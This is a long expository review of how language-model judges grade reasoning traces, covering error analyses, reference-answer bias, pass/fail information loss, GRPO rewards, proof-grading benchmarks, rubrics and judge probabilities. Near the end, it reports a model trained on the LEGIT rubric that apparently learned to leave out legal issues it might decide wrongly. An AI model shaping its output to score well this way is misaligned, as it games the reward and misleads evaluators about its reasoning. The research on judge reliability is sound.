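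On proof-like problems, the share of correct answers that come with sound solutions can be very low. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems, in which only 12.5% of o1's correct answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with a fully correct solution. Both models are now old, and "fully correct" is a strict standard.

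### How much the errors matter

A trace can contain a false step and still give a good argument for its answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 traces by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The final answer was correct in 154 traces, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error. They sorted the 24 by the part that the error played:

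- In 8, the model repaired the error or abandoned the line of thought that contained it.
- In 7, the error was in a side remark.
- In 7, it was a numerical or algebraic mistake too small to change the answer.
- In 2, the argument for the answer failed.

Only two of the correct answers, about 1%, lacked a valid argument. One was to a question about what happens to a resonance frequency when a mute goes on a violin's bridge. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but the model's argument was about the wrong quantity. Yeadon and colleagues warn that the people who labelled the traces had the reference answer, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in traces that agreed with it.

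In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied more systematically which errors matter. They divided 1,260 traces from five models into about 248,000 short steps and used language models to link each step to the earlier ones it relied on. A judge then marked the erroneous steps in the mathematics and science traces, and the links showed whether each error had fed into the final answer. For the three reasoning models, which write long traces with many checks and changes of direction, 79.6% of erroneous steps did not feed into the answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. The table gives the results on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

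| Model | Erroneous steps | Not used | Fed into a correct answer | Fed into a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 3,398 | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2,928 | 86% | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-oss-120B (reasoning) | 1,409 | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (plain) | 438 | 39% | 23% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (plain) | 405 | 29% | 12% | 60% |

Plain models usually write one line of argument from start to finish, so their errors are more likely to affect the answer. This may be why Advani's results for small plain models look so much worse than those for reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception on competition mathematics, where 90% of its errors also went unused.

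The error labels are only moderately reliable. When Lee and colleagues checked 153 flagged steps by hand, 61% were clear errors, 19% were partly wrong and 20% were not errors. The share of unused errors seems more robust. When GPT-5.1 replaced the Gemini models as annotator of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, this share changed only from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share of errors that fed into a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the breakdown of the used errors is much less certain.

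QwQ-32B averaged 17 flagged steps per GPQA question, which is still more than ten if only 61% were clear errors. A judge that failed a trace for any false step would therefore be almost useless on long traces, because it would fail nearly all of them, including many in which the model noticed and corrected its mistake. An evaluator has to specify whether the check covers everything the model wrote or only the steps behind its answer.

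Self-correction also makes it harder to interpret the share of flawed traces that reach the correct answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the document still reached the correct answer. In some of these, the model had used a memorised fact instead of the document. In others, it had made a mistake and then corrected it, which gives little reason to distrust the answer.

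### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

An answer check can also fail a trace in which every step is correct. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models logical operators, some with invented names, and a table defining each. The models had to apply an operator several times in a row and state whether the result was true or false. On 450 problems with seven applications, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers. In all 31, its last step correctly reached "true", but it then answered "false".

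The mistake was easy to find from the written steps. In a new conversation, Claude correctly reported what the last step had computed in all 31 traces, and GPT-4o did so in 30. The failure may be rare outside this artificial task, since GPT-4o made no errors on the problems with seven applications. But it shows that a wrong answer doesn't prove the derivation was faulty.

An incorrect reference answer is probably a more common reason for failing a sound trace. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of them. A model that gets the physics right fails an answer check against such a reference.

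### When the judge already has the answer

A judge that relies on the reference answer can end up checking the answer instead of the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics traces, first without the correct answer and then with it. With the answer, the judges flagged an additional 30% of the traces that had reached a wrong answer. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and an error in the steps, they flagged 8 percentage points fewer, but the margin of error runs from 20 fewer to 3 more, so there may be no difference. The prompt had stated that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

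Yeadon and colleagues then kept the traces fixed and gave seven of the judges false reference answers. When a flawed trace's own wrong answer was presented as the "known correct" one, the share of traces flagged fell by 66 percentage points compared with the true reference, and by 39 compared with no reference. In 98 of the 177 cases where a judge had found the exact step of the first error without a reference, the judge passed the trace when given the false one.

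When sound traces came with a wrong reference answer, the share that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judges placed the error in an intermediate step where the human and AI labels showed none. A judge can therefore report a specific reasoning error because the final answer doesn't match the reference.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports the first result with a separate test. Four models looked for faulty steps in a public test set, with and without the correct answer. Giving them the answer made no statistically significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

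Answer checks still work well where a reliable reference exists. Among the physics traces, 107 contained an error, and 83 of those had a wrong answer. Failing exactly the traces with wrong answers would catch 83 of the 107 and raise no false alarms, for an average of sensitivity and specificity of 0.89. Without the reference answer, the best of the eight judges, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.84, and the mean across all eight was 0.64. Comparing answers is cheaper than using any of these judges and more accurate overall, but it misses all 24 flawed traces with correct answers.

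### How much one verdict can carry

The second loss occurs even if the judge reads every step and makes no mistakes. Information theory measures it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a share p of traces pass, a verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict conveys an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50% and less at any other rate. At 90% it conveys 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, because most verdicts are the pass that the evaluator expected. Naming the first wrong step in a 13-step trace, or reporting that there is none, can convey up to log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits.

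A judge that makes mistakes provides less information. In the worked example from the first section, experts found 80 of 100 traces sound, and the judge passed 76 of those and 12 of the 20 flawed ones. The experts' verdicts carry 0.72 bits each. The judge's carry 0.53 bits each, but 0.42 of that is unrelated to whether the experts found the trace sound. Each of the judge's verdicts therefore gives about 0.11 bits about the experts' opinion, 15% of what an expert's verdict would give.

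Pass/fail verdicts can't rank two traces that both pass or both fail. If a fraction p of traces pass, two randomly chosen traces get the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 50% and reaches 82% when the pass rate is 90%. If a developer has a model write eight solutions and seven pass, the verdicts don't help the developer choose the best of the seven.

### The cost in sample size

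Verdicts also weaken any comparison between reasoning quality and something else, such as an expert's grade. For example, suppose that trace quality Q follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge passes every trace above the median (V = 1) and fails those below it (V = −1).

1. V has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with Q is the average of Q × V.
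2. V always has the same sign as Q, so Q × V is the absolute value of Q. For a standard normal variable, this averages √(2/π) = 0.80.
3. If a grade Y equals rQ plus unrelated noise and also has standard deviation 1, its correlation with Q is r and its correlation with V is 0.80r.
4. The number of traces needed to detect a weak correlation is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its square. Verdicts therefore require 1/(2/π) = π/2 = 1.57 times as many traces.

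The loss grows as the cut moves away from the median. For any pass rate p, the factor in step 2 is φ(z)/√(p(1 − p)), where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the cut z.

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | Pairs with the same verdict | Correlations multiplied by | Traces needed, compared with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.80 | 1.57 times |
| 80% | 0.72 | 68% | 0.70 | 2.04 times |
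| 90% | 0.47 | 82% | 0.58 | 2.92 times |
| 99% | 0.08 | 98% | 0.27 | 13.9 times |

The same factor applies when comparing two models. Suppose one model's traces are better than another's by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives pass rates of 58% and 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 390 traces per model when using exact scores and about 620 when using pass/fail verdicts.

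These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that quality varies smoothly. If every trace were either perfect or worthless, a pass/fail verdict would lose no information. Proofs are sometimes close to that, since one false step can leave the whole result unproved.

The other assumption is that the alternative to a verdict is an exact score, which no judge provides. Cutting a noisy score at its median still multiplies its correlations by 0.80 if the score is normally distributed, so noise alone doesn't remove the loss. The loss disappears only if the judge is accurate enough with two categories, compared with a scale, to make up for it, which has to be determined by testing finer scales. A scale also helps only if the judge uses its range, and the Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score.

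### Identical verdicts in training

This loss of information directly affects training when verdicts serve as rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

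Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 16/64: five like trace A, two like B and one like C. The table shows the advantages under three kinds of reward. The graded scores are invented for the example.

| Reward | Each A | Each B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Pass/fail reasoning check | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Graded score (A = 1, B = 0.2, C = 0.7) | +0.70 | −1.66 | −0.18 |

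The answer check reinforces cancelling the sixes as strongly as it reinforces the correct method. The reasoning check discourages cancelling the sixes, but it discourages C's mostly correct working just as much. Only the graded score counts C's slip as a minor fault.

If all eight attempts get the same verdict, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the differences among the attempts, however large. This becomes more common as the model improves. If each attempt passes independently with 90% probability, all eight get the same verdict on 43% of problems. At 99% probability, the figure is 92%.

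Developers can respond by replacing easy problems with harder ones. The issue also arises only with methods that measure rewards relative to a group. Mang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which instead compares each reward with a learned prediction, so identical rewards don't automatically cancel out.

A zero advantage can also be better than what an unreliable scale would produce. Suppose eight equally good traces get graded scores of 0.90 and 0.91, four of each, only because of noise. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for four failures and four passes. Training would then push the model towards whatever the judge happened to score 0.01 higher.

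### The case for two categories

Grades are often used to choose between two actions. A developer adds a solution to a training set or leaves it out, and a monitoring system stops an agent or lets it continue. A graded score would still need a cut-off, and its extra detail would not matter after the choice was made. But a score lets the evaluator set the cut-off and move it later. With a pass/fail verdict, the cut-off is implicit in the judge's decision and can change when another model replaces the judge.

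People also apply a simple criterion more consistently than a detailed one. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently examined the same 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 86% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% on which step was the first wrong one. The annotators also rated each trace's coherence and named the type of error. The most common coherence rating made up 92% of the ratings, and about three-quarters of the error labels fell into two categories. The main study dropped both questions.

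Some of that gap comes from chance, since two people choosing between two options often agree by luck. In the main study, the physicists and a debate between language models agreed on whether a trace had an error 79% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with about 15% for random choice. If both reported errors in 45% of traces, as in the final labels, they would agree by chance on the yes/no question about 50% of the time. Corrected in the same way as Cohen's kappa, agreement is roughly 0.58 on whether there was an error and 0.43 on where it was. Agreement is still higher on the yes/no question, but by much less than in the raw figures.

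Averaging makes up for much of the lost precision when the evaluator is assessing a model as a whole. A pass rate of 73% from 1,000 traces has a margin of sampling error of about 2.8 points either way, and 10,000 traces reduce it to 0.9. If verdicts need 1.57 times as many traces as exact scores for the same precision, the evaluator can usually grade the extra traces. Averaging doesn't remove the judge's systematic errors, but they would affect an average of graded scores too.

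Averaging verdicts helps much less with a single trace. Yang and colleagues found that repeated verdicts from one judge are strongly correlated. Even a split vote mainly measures the judge's uncertainty, and the judge's verdict probability can give similar information without the repetition. Neither measures how serious an error is, because a judge could be completely certain that B and C both fail.

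Collecting more verdicts also cannot recover differences that the two categories never recorded. Suppose two models each pass 80% of the time, but one fails only through arithmetic slips like C's and the other only through false methods like B's. Their pass rates will stay equal no matter how many traces the judge grades. A developer could fix the first model's failures by giving it a calculator, but the second model would still use false methods if it had one.

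## Whether finer scales and rubrics recover the lost information

A judge can record more than pass or fail if the evaluator gives it a scale with more values or several separate questions. Either change recovers information only if the judge can reliably tell the extra grades apart. Suppose a judge scores traces from 0 to 100, and its score for the same trace varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. It will put two traces whose average scores differ by 5 points in the right order 64% of the time, and even with a difference of 20 points it will do so only 92% of the time.

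Mathematical proofs are a good test case because olympiad graders already score them from 0 to 7, so researchers can compare a judge's grades with human ones. Human grades also vary, though, and the two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' olympiad study gave the same grade to only 58% of solutions.

### Proof grades from 0 to 7

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, describe IMO-Bench, a set of tests that Google DeepMind built at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). One part has 60 problems that require a full proof. Experts can give any whole number from 0 to 7, but the general guidelines describe only four grades:

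- 7: correct, rigorous and complete.
- 6: almost correct, with minor errors.
- 1: mostly incorrect, with some relevant results.
- 0: completely incorrect or irrelevant.

The jump from 1 to 6 follows olympiad practice, where most solutions get either 5 to 7 points for essentially solving the problem or 0 to 2 for not solving it. Luong and colleagues still prefer a scale to a pass/fail verdict, partly because graders can disagree about whether a claim needs more justification. On a scale, that disagreement may lower the score by a point instead of turning a pass into a fail.

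ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that contains the problem, the solution, a reference solution and guidelines for that problem. It must give each solution a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7. ProofAutoGrader and experts graded the same 840 solutions, 60 from each of 14 models. The correlation between the judge's average grade for a model and the experts' average was 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones.

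The grades for single proofs were less reliable. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial", which affects partial credit but not a pass rate. Luong and colleagues also describe more serious grading errors. One solution showed that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concluded that B ≥ C. ProofAutoGrader often missed errors of this kind. Another solution took an approach that the guidelines didn't cover, and its main lemma left out a condition. An expert gave it 6 because the condition was easy to supply, but ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong.

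Averaging explains how a judge can make such errors and still reach a correlation of 0.96. Suppose expert grades have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the judge's grades differ from them by a random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

1. On single proofs, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 2.5²) = 0.77.
2. Averaged over 30 problems, the error shrinks to 2.5/√30 = 0.46 points.
3. The experts' averages for the 14 models on the easier problems run from 0.8 to 6.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6.
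4. Across models, the correlation is therefore 1.6/√(1.6² + 0.46²) = 0.96.

This works only for errors that don't depend on which model wrote the proof. A correlation is also unaffected by inflation that raises all models' grades equally, and Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader tends to grade too high. On 170 internal Google systems, the correlation was 0.87, perhaps because those systems were closer in quality.

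A separate test, IMO-GradingBench, measures how well a judge grades one proof at a time. It has 1,000 solutions with expert grades. The judge receives only the problem and the solution, and sorts each solution into one of the four categories. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Judge | Correct category | Average error, in points out of 7 |
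|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | 47.3% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 1.4 |
| o3 | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 50.2% | 1.3 |

Gemini Deep Think chose the correct category less often than o3, but its grades were slightly closer to the experts' on average, so which model ranks higher depends on the measure used.

The judge's four categories convert only to 0, 1, 6 or 7, but the experts sometimes gave grades from 2 to 5, so even a perfect judge would have an average error of about 0.3 points here. The best judge's error was 1.3 points. Most of that came from misjudging proofs, and a scale with all eight grades from 0 to 7 could have removed only a small part of it.

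### Four grades and a pass mark

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested newer judges on the same solutions and gave them a reference solution, but not each problem's marking scheme. The judges again had to choose 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The table shows the results on a random sample of 200.

| Judge | Pass/fail agreement with experts | Kappa | Rank correlation with expert grades | Cost of 200 gradings |
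|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default) | 84.0% | 0.66 | 0.71 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Fails every proof | 71.5% | 0 | none | $0 |

Experts failed 143 of the 200 proofs, so a grader that failed every proof without reading it would agree with them 71.5% of the time. Gemma's agreement was only eight points higher, at 79.5%, but its kappa of 0.57 is well above zero because a judge that passed proofs at random at Gemma's rate would agree with the experts only about 53% of the time.

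The best judge also depends on whether the evaluator needs pass/fail verdicts or graded scores. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest pass/fail agreement (87.5%) but the lowest rank correlation, while the two most expensive models had the highest rank correlations. Grayzel concludes that a frontier judge is still safer for graded scores, but the evidence is thin. The three cheaper judges had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 on all 1,000 solutions, and Grayzel did not run the expensive judges on the full set. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was also the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%.

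The missing grades add little to the average error, but they matter near the pass mark. On the full set, the three cheaper judges unanimously passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed, and 32 of those had expert grades of 4 or 5. The judges could give a mostly right but incomplete proof only a 1 or a 6, and a 6 passes. If a full scale had led the judges to fail all 32, agreement would have risen from 87.9% to 91.1%. That is the largest possible gain on those proofs, since a judge with all eight grades might still give some of them a 6.

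The restricted scale fits some sets of proofs worse than others. On ProofBench, a second set that Grayzel used, 122 of the 435 expert grades (28%) were between 2 and 5.

Counting how many of three judges give a proof a pass verdict also produces a small scale, from 0 to 3, and the evaluator can choose the cut-off. Requiring two passes accepted 91% of the good proofs, but 26% of the accepted proofs were ones the experts had failed. Requiring three lowered that share to 15% but accepted only 78% of the good proofs. Like repeated votes from one judge, however, the count doesn't measure how serious an error is.

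### Explanations before the grade

A more detailed grade might need more careful reading, which evaluators often try to encourage by having the judge explain its assessment before grading. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested this on two human-graded sets of competition mathematics, including IMO-GradingBench. Free-form explanations often made the grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. Explanations with a prescribed structure often improved agreement over grading without one, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

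The most reliable method was to prompt the judge to compare the solution explicitly with a reference answer in a single pass. Its correlation with human grades was among the three highest for all five models, and the highest for three of them. More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and debates between judges, consistently did worse than simpler ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ospanov and colleagues, who found that reasoning before grading doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's agreement with experts. The kind of reasoning may explain the difference. Their judges used a reasoning mode trained by the developer, whereas a free explanation is text the judge is prompted to write.

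An explanation can also mislead the judge that writes it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against written criteria. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and the models trained on their verdicts did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

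However, this can't be the full explanation. A judge that gives only a verdict can't follow a mistaken critique either, yet training on such verdicts gave the best result in only three comparisons. The rest of the advantage may come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

### Separate criteria and the halo effect

Another approach is to have the judge score several qualities separately. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how typos and other small changes to a question affect a model's answers. In one part, GPT-5 graded Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning traces on multiple-choice questions. It gave scores from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity and justification of the answer, followed by an overall score.

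These scores all correlated with one another at 0.9 or higher, and the overall score correlated with each of the others at 0.94 or higher, so Romanou and colleagues analysed only the overall score. If four scores all correlate at exactly 0.9, a single combined score accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 92.5% of their variation. Some of the remaining 7.5% is probably noise, so the separate scores add very little.

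Psychologists call it the "halo effect" when a rater's general impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. For example, an interviewer who likes a candidate's manner may rate the candidate's technical knowledge too highly. Brittlebench's format could encourage this because the judge wrote all its scores in one reply, so each score could depend on the ones before it.

High correlations between scores could come from a halo effect or from real overlap between the qualities, since a trace that skips steps may also be less coherent and less clear. A researcher could distinguish these by changing one quality at a time, for example by shortening a trace without making it harder to read, and checking which scores fall. Mittal and Arike's deletion test suggests a halo effect, because their judges gave high completeness scores to traces that had lost most of their middle steps. Scoring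 each quality in a separate call would stop one score from influencing the next, but the same general impression could still affect every call.

The overall score was still useful when averaged. Changes to the questions lowered the average from about 89 to 87 across more than 120,000 traces. With so many traces, pass/fail verdicts might have shown a drop too.

### A rubric of yes/no questions

A rubric can avoid general qualities such as clarity and ask questions with definite answers. For the task of reducing 16/64, it might look like this:

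| Question | Points | A: divides by 16 | B: cancels the sixes | C: slips on 64/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the method valid for every fraction? | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Does the trace divide by 16, the greatest common factor? | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Does it state that 16/16 is 1? | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Does it state that 64/16 is 4? | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Is the final answer 1/4? | 3 | yes | yes | no |
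| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **3** | **6** |

The rubric separates B and C, which a pass/fail reasoning check does not, and the individual answers show where each went wrong. The judge also doesn't have to choose between a 6 and a 7 for a trace.

Adding up many yes/no answers can produce an informative score even if each answer is a poor measure of quality. Suppose any two answers have a correlation of ρ, and that they are correlated only because both depend on the quality of the trace. The correlation between the average of k answers and that quality is then

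√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.3, this is 0.55 for one question, 0.83 for five and 0.95 for twenty. The assumption about why the answers are correlated matters. If a halo effect causes the correlation, asking more questions measures the judge's general impression more precisely, including any errors in it. Questions about different parts of the trace are less likely to have this problem.

The score also depends on the choices of whoever wrote the rubric. If the method were worth 1 point and the final answer 6, B would get 6 points and C would get 3, although the judge had given the same answers. The rubric also favours one route. A trace that halves both numbers four times (16/64 = 8/32 = 4/16 = 2/8 = 1/4) is entirely correct, but it gets 7 out of 10 because it never divides by 16. ProofAutoGrader's harsh grade for the unexpected proof was a similar failure. Evaluators who want to compare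 scores over time therefore have to keep both the judge and the rubric fixed.

### Rubrics from court judgments

Legal reasoning is a harder test for this method because a good argument has to find the relevant issues as well as decide them correctly. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a collection of about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative cases. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claim and has to predict the court's order. Gemini 2.0 Flash creates the rubric by breaking the real judgment into a tree of issues. In an insurance case, for example, one issue might be whether a death was an accident, with a sub-issue of whether the cause was external.

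The score has a maximum of 10 points. For a case with N issues below the main claim:

- Predicting the correct order earns 5 points.
- Each issue that the trace covers earns 2/N points.
- Each issue that it covers and decides correctly earns another 3/N points.

The weights can produce odd scores. In a case with six issues, a trace that covers all of them and decides five correctly but predicts the wrong order gets 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 points, while a trace that guesses the right order without discussing any issue gets 5.

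Two groups of licensed lawyers applied the rubric to traces for 44 cases. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that here penalised large disagreements more heavily, as QWK does. Researchers commonly treat 0.67 as the minimum acceptable value. The GPT and Gemini judges had alphas of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, but two smaller open models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B, reached only 0.53 and 0.20, so a detailed rubric doesn't make up for a weak judge. Half the points depend on the final order, which is easy to check, so these figures probably overstate agreement on the reasoning.

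The disagreements were mostly in one direction, so adding up many answers doesn't cancel them out. Compared with the lawyers, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave too much credit for both coverage and correctness because it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right ones but not equivalent.

Lee, On and colleagues also compared the rubric with a single score from 0 to 10, for which the judge models received the full court judgment and descriptions of what scores of 0, 3, 7 and 10 meant. The models agreed with one another more when they used the issue rubric. This suggests that replacing the judge with another model would change a detailed rubric's score less. The comparison measured agreement between models, not agreement with lawyers, so it doesn't show that the rubric is more accurate. The final order's fixed 5 points may account for some of the increase in agreement.

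Writing the rubrics with a language model adds another source of error. Lee, On and colleagues corrected the 300 test cases by hand but left the training cases as the model had written them. They found faults in about 6% of a sample of 306 issues from the training cases, mostly claims with no basis in the stated facts. That is a low rate, but the model was working from judgments in which a court had already identified and decided the issues, and a model writing a rubric for an unsolved problem has no such source.

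### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

If a judge can't assign fine grades reliably, it might still be able to say which of two answers is better. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how consistent such preferences are. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, and two measures need no human labels:

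- Local inconsistency is the share of pairs for which the preference doesn't hold when the two answers swap places.
- Global inconsistency is the smallest number of the 30 judgments that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

A judge that compares answers in pairs can contradict itself even when each choice is reasonable on its own. It might prefer answer A to B for clarity, B to C for completeness and C to A for brevity. Scoring each answer once prevents this cycle because numbers have an order, but scores can tie, and they can change if the judge grades again. Feng and colleagues report serious reliability problems with both pairwise comparison and scoring.

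Judges had the most trouble with answers of similar quality, the ones a finer scale is supposed to separate. In the harder half of SAGE, the same model wrote all six answers to each question. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent there as in the easier half, where the answers came from six models of very different ability. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. This matters for training, where a judge often compares several attempts by one model.

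Rubrics made judges somewhat more consistent. When judges first wrote their own criteria for a question, local inconsistency fell by 16.1% and global inconsistency by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues think that without fixed criteria a judge applies different standards to different pairs. On complex tasks, people were no more consistent than the judges. Their preferences failed the swap test in 33% of pairs, and an average of 6.5 judgments per question had to change to give a consistent ranking.

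Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both consistency measures. But among the 13 judges in SAGE, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate on tests with known answers, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89.

### Graded scores as training rewards

Identical verdicts do the most harm in training, because methods such as GRPO learn only from differences between attempts at the same problem. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards. Each question had its own weighted criteria, which the judge assessed one at a time, so even the true/false verdicts added up to a graded reward. Ties were still common. In one of their examples, six of eight attempts get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied.

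They trained two small Qwen models with two different judges, then had a larger model grade the results on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings. The effect on the trained models was less consistent:

| Judge during training | Comparisons in which ratings gave the better model | Effect of ratings on the judge's accuracy |
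|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 | higher in three of four settings |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | lower in all four settings |

If the format made no difference, ratings would win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time, so the overall result is weak. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is stronger, though many of the differences are small. The largest was an increase from 0.557 to 0.589 on a set of research questions. GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the results, belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B and may share some of its preferences.

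GPT-OSS-20B was a less accurate judge when it gave ratings instead of true/false verdicts, but training on the ratings usually produced better models. This is possible because a reward can be wrong about whether an attempt meets a criterion and still rank the attempts correctly. For example, a judge that scores every attempt two points too low is inaccurate, but the differences between attempts stay the same. Ratings were also more repeatable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings. An evaluator who chose a judge for training by accuracy alone could therefore pick the less useful format.

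Detailed rewards can have side effects. When Lee, On and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with the LEGIT score as its reward, the model predicted more court orders correctly and decided more issues correctly, but its traces covered fewer issues. It had probably learned to leave out issues it might get wrong, even though the rubric gives points for raising an issue and takes none away for deciding it incorrectly. The total score improved, but the separate coverage score showed the drop in issues covered.

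## Reading the judge's probabilities and internal state instead of its verdict

Finer scales and rubrics change what the judge writes, but an evaluator can also get more information from the same grading run without changing the prompt. At each point in its reply, the judge computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one. The verdict shows only the chosen token, but an evaluator can also read the probabilities. The judge computes them from its activations, the thousands of numbers produced in each of its layers, and an evaluator can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read those too.

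### The verdict probability and the expected score

Suppose a judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.62 and "fail" 0.20, with the remaining 0.18 spread over tokens that are not verdicts. The verdict probability ignores the other tokens:

verdict probability = P(pass) / (P(pass) + P(fail)) = 0.62 / 0.82 = 0.76

Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "pass" and "Pass", so the evaluator adds up their probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) found 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary that a careless rule for matching tokens to verdicts would count as "no", including "November". Counting them made almost no difference to the paper's results, because the model rarely gives such tokens much probability where a verdict belongs.

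On a scale with more values, the evaluator can multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

Here are three traces that a judge scores from 1 to 5:

| Trace | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 3.4 |
| R | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 4.2 |

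A judge that reports only its most likely score gives both P and Q a 4, even though its probabilities lean towards 5 for P and towards 3 for Q. P's expected score is 0.8 points higher than Q's.

The expected score also loses information, since P and R both get 4.2. The judge rates P as good with small faults but splits its probability for R between perfect and worthless, which can happen when a whole proof depends on one doubtful step. An expected score therefore mixes the quality of a trace with the judge's uncertainty about it. The verdict probability doesn't measure quality directly either, since a small slip and a false method both get a probability of passing near zero if the judge is certain that they should fail.

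### How much the expected score recovers

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two kinds of score using pairs of chat answers with known human preferences. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The expected value beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across different prompt formats and sets of answers. The table shows the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score, with half credit for ties. The judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation.

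| Judge and data | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all of RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
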